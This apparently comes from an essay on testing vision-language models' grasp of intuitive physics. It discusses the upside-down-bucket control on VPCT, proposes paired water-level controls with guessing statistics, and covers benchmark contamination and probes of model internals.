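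Comparing models with children is most misleading when the result is given as a mental age. According to *The potential* (2025), a paper on using language models as theories of the mind, a study based on Piaget's stages estimated that GPT-4o had the cognitive abilities of a 20-year-old. On a short version of BabyVision, its much stronger successor GPT-5.2 scored about 20 percent, half the average of three-year-olds. Both figures can be accurate, because a model's abilities do not develop in the same order as a child's, and a single age hides this difference.

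Frank, a co-author of LEVANTE-bench, is also one of the main advocates of the comparison. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), he argues for borrowing the methods of developmental psychology, which has long studied "another kind of alien intelligence: human children". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and makes the same case. Young children can't reliably explain their answers and sometimes succeed for the wrong reasons, so researchers have had to design tests that don't rely on right answers alone.

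The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Weidinger's objection is strongest against interpreting a model's score as if it were a person's, while Frank and Mitchell recommend the experimental methods, not the scores. Judging by LEVANTE-bench, the useful results are the mismatches, such as models that handle fractions but miscount objects, because they help identify which step to test next.

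A mismatch between children and commercial models is still hard to trace to one cause because they differ in so many ways. Tan and colleagues had no model trained on a child's experience to include. *BabyVLM-V2* describes a small model, trained from scratch on infant-centred recordings, that beat GPT-4o on some of ten tasks adapted from a test for babies and toddlers. Researchers could train such a model with and without footage of people pouring water, which they could not do with children, to test whether watching water affects how it answers the tilted-bottle question.

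## Controls that separate an invariant from a shortcut

Researchers have already run the kind of control experiment that the water-level task still lacks on another test, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT). Each of its 100 pictures shows a ball, some ramps and three buckets, and the task is to predict which bucket the ball will fall into. According to *VPCT*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, three volunteers each got all 100 right. Vision-language models scored below 50 percent in April 2025, when guessing would have given 33 percent. Within about a year, the best score on the public leaderboard was 91 percent.

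### Buckets turned upside down

In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, a Google DeepMind paper, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this progress meant the models understood the physics. They turned the buckets upside down so that no ball could fall into one, and told the models to answer 0 if the ball would not fall into any bucket, so the right answer was always 0. They also asked separately whether the buckets were upside down, using a mix of original and altered pictures. The table gives the results in percent.

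| Result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original pictures | 48 | 96 |
| Right with upside-down buckets | 3 | 4 |
| Chose the upside-down bucket that was right in the original | 42 | 87 |
| Right about whether buckets were upside down | 82 | 100 |

In one explanation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the last slope "guides the ball directly into the left bucket", even though that bucket was upside down. In case the model had misunderstood the sketches, Geirhos and colleagues also tested it on realistic versions of the altered pictures, and it still answered incorrectly. Since the model could always recognize that the buckets were upside down, they concluded that it had used a shortcut and did not understand the physics.

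The evidence for a shortcut is strong, because a model that checked whether the ball could enter the bucket would not have scored 4 percent. The evidence that the model doesn't understand the physics is weaker. It still chose where the ball would have landed in 87 percent of the altered pictures, so it could apparently follow the ball down the ramps. It may also have read the question as asking where the ball ends up, which is effectively the question in the original pictures. A human score on the altered pictures would show how easy it is to misread the question that way.

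It also matters that only the separate question drew attention to the buckets. In *Seeing is not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that see the decisive evidence but don't use it, which they call process failure. They asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. A good answer would list the cars or ask which one the person meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 3 percent of the time, but 89 percent when prompted to list the candidates before answering. The other four models reached only 15 to 45 percent with that prompt, and 87 to 91 percent with a more explicit procedure of inspecting, judging and deciding.

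The errors on the upside-down buckets could well be another process failure. One could test this by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe the buckets and then, in the same conversation, asking where the ball goes. If its score rose sharply, that would mean it knows the relevant physics but doesn't apply it unprompted.

### Five pairs of water-level items

The same method would work for the tilted bottle. It changes one fact that reverses the answer, keeps everything else the same, and separately checks that the model detects the change. Nobody has run the test proposed below on models, children or adults. The scores in its table are calculated from the answers each rule would give.

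Every item uses the same bottle as before, 6 cm wide, 12 cm tall and half full. Items come in matched pairs with the same four answer pictures but different right answers, so a model can't learn anything from the options alone. The right answer is always one of the pictures, so a bias against unusual replies such as 0 can't make a model fail.

**Rolling the camera.** In both pictures, the bottle leans 30 degrees to the right on the page. The ground is level with the page in the first picture. In the second, the camera has been rolled so that the ground rises 20 degrees to the right on the page, which means the bottle really leans by 50 degrees. The four candidate water lines are level with the page, rising 20 degrees to the right, parallel to the bottle's base, and tilted 30 degrees in the opposite direction from the base. All four enclose the same amount of water. The page-level line is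 correct in the first picture, and the line rising 20 degrees is correct in the second.

A sloping table in an upright picture would look the same as a level table in a rolled one, so the picture has to show which way gravity points. Confusing the two is a real risk, since Akiyama's pupils drew the water parallel to a sloping stand. In Gao and colleagues' task on liquid surfaces, a steel ball falls beside the container, and the program measures the angle between the water and the ball's acceleration. Hu and colleagues used a chequered floor for spatial reference and a red cap to mark which way the bottle points. In a still picture, a weight hanging on a string would show the direction of gravity, as the falling ball does.

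Even specialised systems have trouble with rolled pictures. *GravCal* (2026) tested GeoCalib, a leading program that estimates the direction of gravity from an image, on 26,446 images taken with the camera upright, sideways and upside down. GeoCalib did well on nearly upright images, but its average error over the whole set was about the same as if it had assumed every image was upright. The model in *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* estimated an object's orientation to within 30 degrees on 37 percent of images turned upside down, but on only 0.2 percent of those turned 90 degrees. A model that fails the rolled item may therefore have failed to identify which way is down, so the examiner should ask separately which way the string hangs.

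One control uses water that froze while the bottle was upright. If the ice sticks to the glass, it tilts with the bottle. The correct surface line is then parallel to the base, and a model that always answers with a horizontal line gets the item wrong. The paired item shows the same bottle with liquid water. The starting picture for the frozen item should show the ice rather than the water before freezing, because water expands by about 9 percent when it freezes, so 6 cm of water becomes about 6.5 cm of ice.

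**Freezing at a tilt.** A model could pass the last pair by assuming that the surface of ice is always parallel to the base. To catch this, the water freezes while the bottle leans 30 degrees, and someone then stands the bottle upright. The surface now slopes 30 degrees and is higher on the side that was lower during freezing. In the matched item, the ice melts after the bottle is upright, so the surface is level. The answer options are a level line, a 30-degree slope in each direction and a 15-degree slope.

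**Accelerating the bottle.** The bottle stands upright on the floor of a truck that has been speeding up at a steady 2 metres per second squared for long enough that the water has stopped sloshing. The surface slopes at an angle of

arctan(a/g) = arctan(2/9.81) ≈ 11.5 degrees,

with the higher side at the back. The water reaches 6.61 cm up the rear wall and 5.39 cm up the front one. In the matched item, the truck moves at a constant speed and the water is level. The other two options are the mirror image of the correct slope, which would be right if the truck were braking at the same rate, and a steeper slope. These pictures should not include the hanging weight, because the string would lean back by 11.5 degrees too and give the answer away.

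**Changing the amount.** Three of the four options show a level water line, which meets the lower wall at 7.73 cm, 6 cm or 9.46 cm. The 7.73 cm line shows the right amount of water, the 6 cm line 29 percent too little, and the 9.46 cm line 29 percent too much. The fourth option shows a line parallel to the base. In the matched item, someone pours out 29 percent of the water before tilting the bottle, which makes the 6 cm line correct. Without this item, a model could do well by always assuming that the amount hasn't changed.

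The table shows whether each rule gives the correct answer for the ordinary item and then for the control. When a rule allows more than one option, its answer is a random guess among them, so "1/3" means a one-in-three chance of being correct. The full rule is that the surface of liquid water is perpendicular to effective gravity, ice keeps its shape, and the amount of water changes only if someone adds or removes some.

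| Pair (ordinary item, then control) | Parallel to base | Level with page | Level with ground | Level if liquid, parallel to base if ice | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright camera, rolled camera | wrong, wrong | right, wrong | right, right | right, right | right, right |
| Liquid, frozen before the tilt | wrong, right | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, right | right, right |
| Melted again, frozen at a tilt | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, right |
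| Constant speed, speeding up | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, wrong | right, right |
| Nothing poured out, 29% poured out | wrong, wrong | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 | right, right |
| *Average over the ten items* | *30%* | *47%* | *57%* | *67%* | *100%* |
| *Pairs with both right* | *0%* | *2%* | *22%* | *42%* | *100%* |

The total can mislead even when only complete pairs count. A model that followed the fourth rule would get 42 percent of the pairs right even though it couldn't handle a moving truck or ice that froze at a tilt. The results for each kind of pair are a much better guide to which rule a model follows than the total is.

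Wrong answers are also informative, because most of the wrong options match a particular rule. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can work out what a monkey sees on the back of a card, and likewise sorted every response into one of five types, including a wrong option that looks like the right one and a reply that is not a valid answer. If a model chose the page-level line on the rolled item 18 times out of 20, its rule would be easy to identify, but a model that spread its choices over all four options might be guessing.

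### How many pairs the test needs

A model that guesses among four options gets both items of a pair right with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Over 20 pairs, it would get an average of 1.25 pairs right, and it would have a 0.7 percent chance of getting five or more right.

But plain guessing is too low a bar. As with the conservation videos, a model that doesn't notice the difference between the two items can still get up to 25 percent of the pairs right. The test should therefore ask for a score that such a model would rarely reach. The probability of getting at least k of n pairs right, when each has probability p, is

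P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

With p = 0.25 and 20 pairs, the probability of getting ten or more right is 1.4 percent, so ten is a reasonable pass mark.

A model that always applied the right rule would need far fewer pairs, since guessing at p = 0.25 gets four out of four right only 1 time in 256. But real models also misread pictures. Suppose a model applies the right rule but reads each picture correctly only 80 percent of the time, and otherwise answers wrongly. It gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the pairs right, and with 20 pairs it passes 94 percent of the time. With ten pairs and a pass mark of six, which guessing would reach about 2 percent of the time, the same model would fail more than a quarter of the time. About 20 pairs for each control, or 200 items in all, seems a sensible minimum.

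The 20 pairs have to differ in more than the order of the options. *Egocentric Bias* used each of 28 items in 12 different orders, for 336 answers per model. This cancels out any preference for an option's position but, as with the repeated questions in SPACE, the evidence is closer to 28 independent answers than to 336. In the water-level test, the bottle's shape, tilt and fill level should change from pair to pair.

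### Answers in the training data

Once a test is public, a model's training data may include its answers. In *vpct-1*, camelCase12 publicly posted VPCT's data, including the simulation results, and the file for number 18 gives bucket 1 as the answer. This doesn't show that any model trained on these files, but the upside-down buckets can't rule it out, because a model that had memorised the answer for each arrangement of ramps would also keep choosing the original bucket.

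Testing a model on new pictures would help show whether it can solve the task or has memorized the answers. *SketchVLM* (2026) generated 198 ball-drop pictures with a physics simulator, mainly because VPCT doesn't record the path of the ball. Each picture has one to three randomly placed ramps and four containers instead of VPCT's three, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25 percent. If a model scored 96 percent on VPCT and much less on new pictures of equal difficulty, memorization would be the likely reason.

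Tufino (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on a set of 21 physics questions about relative motion that was not yet public. Most evaluations of this kind use question sets that have been public for years, so it is hard to tell whether a model knows physics or has memorized the questions.

The water-level items would be easy to protect in the same way. A program could draw new bottles at random tilts and calculate the right line for each, and the examiner could keep the pictures private. The principles behind the controls are harder to keep out of training data. Water in an accelerating tank is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may well have seen the formula for the truck. That hardly counts as contamination, because people learn the formula from textbooks too, and the model still has to apply it to the picture. But a model trained on many examples of the five controls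 might pass them all and fail on a sixth, so examiners would have to keep inventing new controls.

### The right rule and the wrong picture

A model may state the rule correctly and still choose the wrong picture. In one example from *PhysicsMind* (2026), several models recalled that a hanging object turns until its centre of mass is directly below the point it hangs from. But they got the direction of the turn wrong because they misjudged where the mass was in the picture.

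Tufino gave each question to each model 30 times and coded all 1,890 responses separately for how the model read the picture, how it reasoned about the physics, and how it coordinated the two. This separated errors about the rule from other errors. A water-level test could do the same by recording whether the model read the tilt correctly, stated a suitable rule, and chose a line that followed from both.

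A perception check must test the fact that decides the answer, because a model may correctly identify a bottle as green and containing water but miss which way the string hangs. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 VL 72B averaged 99.7 percent on questions about colours, shapes and simple movements in videos, but did poorly on intuitive physics in videos of the same format. The paper suggests that the models missed details critical to judging whether an event was physically plausible.

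A fair test would also need human scores, because the controls are not equally hard for people. About 40 percent of adults fail even the ordinary drawing task, and many who pass it would probably choose the level line in the accelerating truck. A model that failed only that pair might do as well as most adults. Its answers would fit the rule for water at rest but not the physics that explains when the rule stops applying.

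### Evidence from inside the model

Even a perfect score would not show how the model reached its answers. It might work out the direction of effective gravity, or it might have a separate rule for each of the five cases. A new control, such as a bottle spinning on a turntable, where the water's surface curves into a bowl, could expose a model that has only those five rules. But no finite set of items can rule out a longer list of rules. Evidence about the model's internal computation could narrow the possibilities.

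One can check whether the model represents which way is down. *Look Up and Look Back* (2026), a paper on mapping places from panoramic images, trained a small predictor to estimate the direction of gravity from the image features in layer 34 of a frozen model. A similar predictor could be trained on a vision-language model's features for the rolled pictures. If it failed, the model would probably not be working out the direction of gravity. If it succeeded, the model would have that information but might not use it to choose the water line.

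To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested this with position codes, the numbers that mark where each part of an image belongs. Mirroring the order of the rows alone changed only 17 to 19 percent of the up-down answers in the Qwen2.5-VL models. Mirroring height inside the vision encoder changed 78 to 84 percent of answers on a set of controlled scenes. The effect depends heavily on where in the model researchers make the change, so a small effect at one point doesn't show that the model ignores vertical position.

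For the water-level task, the most informative experiment would be to rotate the model's internal representation of gravity's direction by 20 degrees without changing the picture. If the line it chose also rotated by 20 degrees, that would be strong evidence that it uses gravity to work out the water line. If its choice did not change with this rotation but did change when the position codes were altered, the better explanation would be that it follows a rule of choosing the line that is horizontal on the page.

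It would also help to know at which layer the decisive detail starts to affect the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced the influence of visual evidence through the layers of several models and found that it became strongly tied to the answer only in late layers. In one small Qwen model, the influence jumped at layer 27. The paper argues that scoring should separate correct use of the evidence from answers that are right by coincidence. If the hanging string had no influence on the answer at any layer, a model that chose the right line in the rolled picture would have done so by chance or by using some other cue.

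All these experiments need access to a model's internals. Outside researchers can run them on open models, but would depend on the developers of the strongest closed models to test those.
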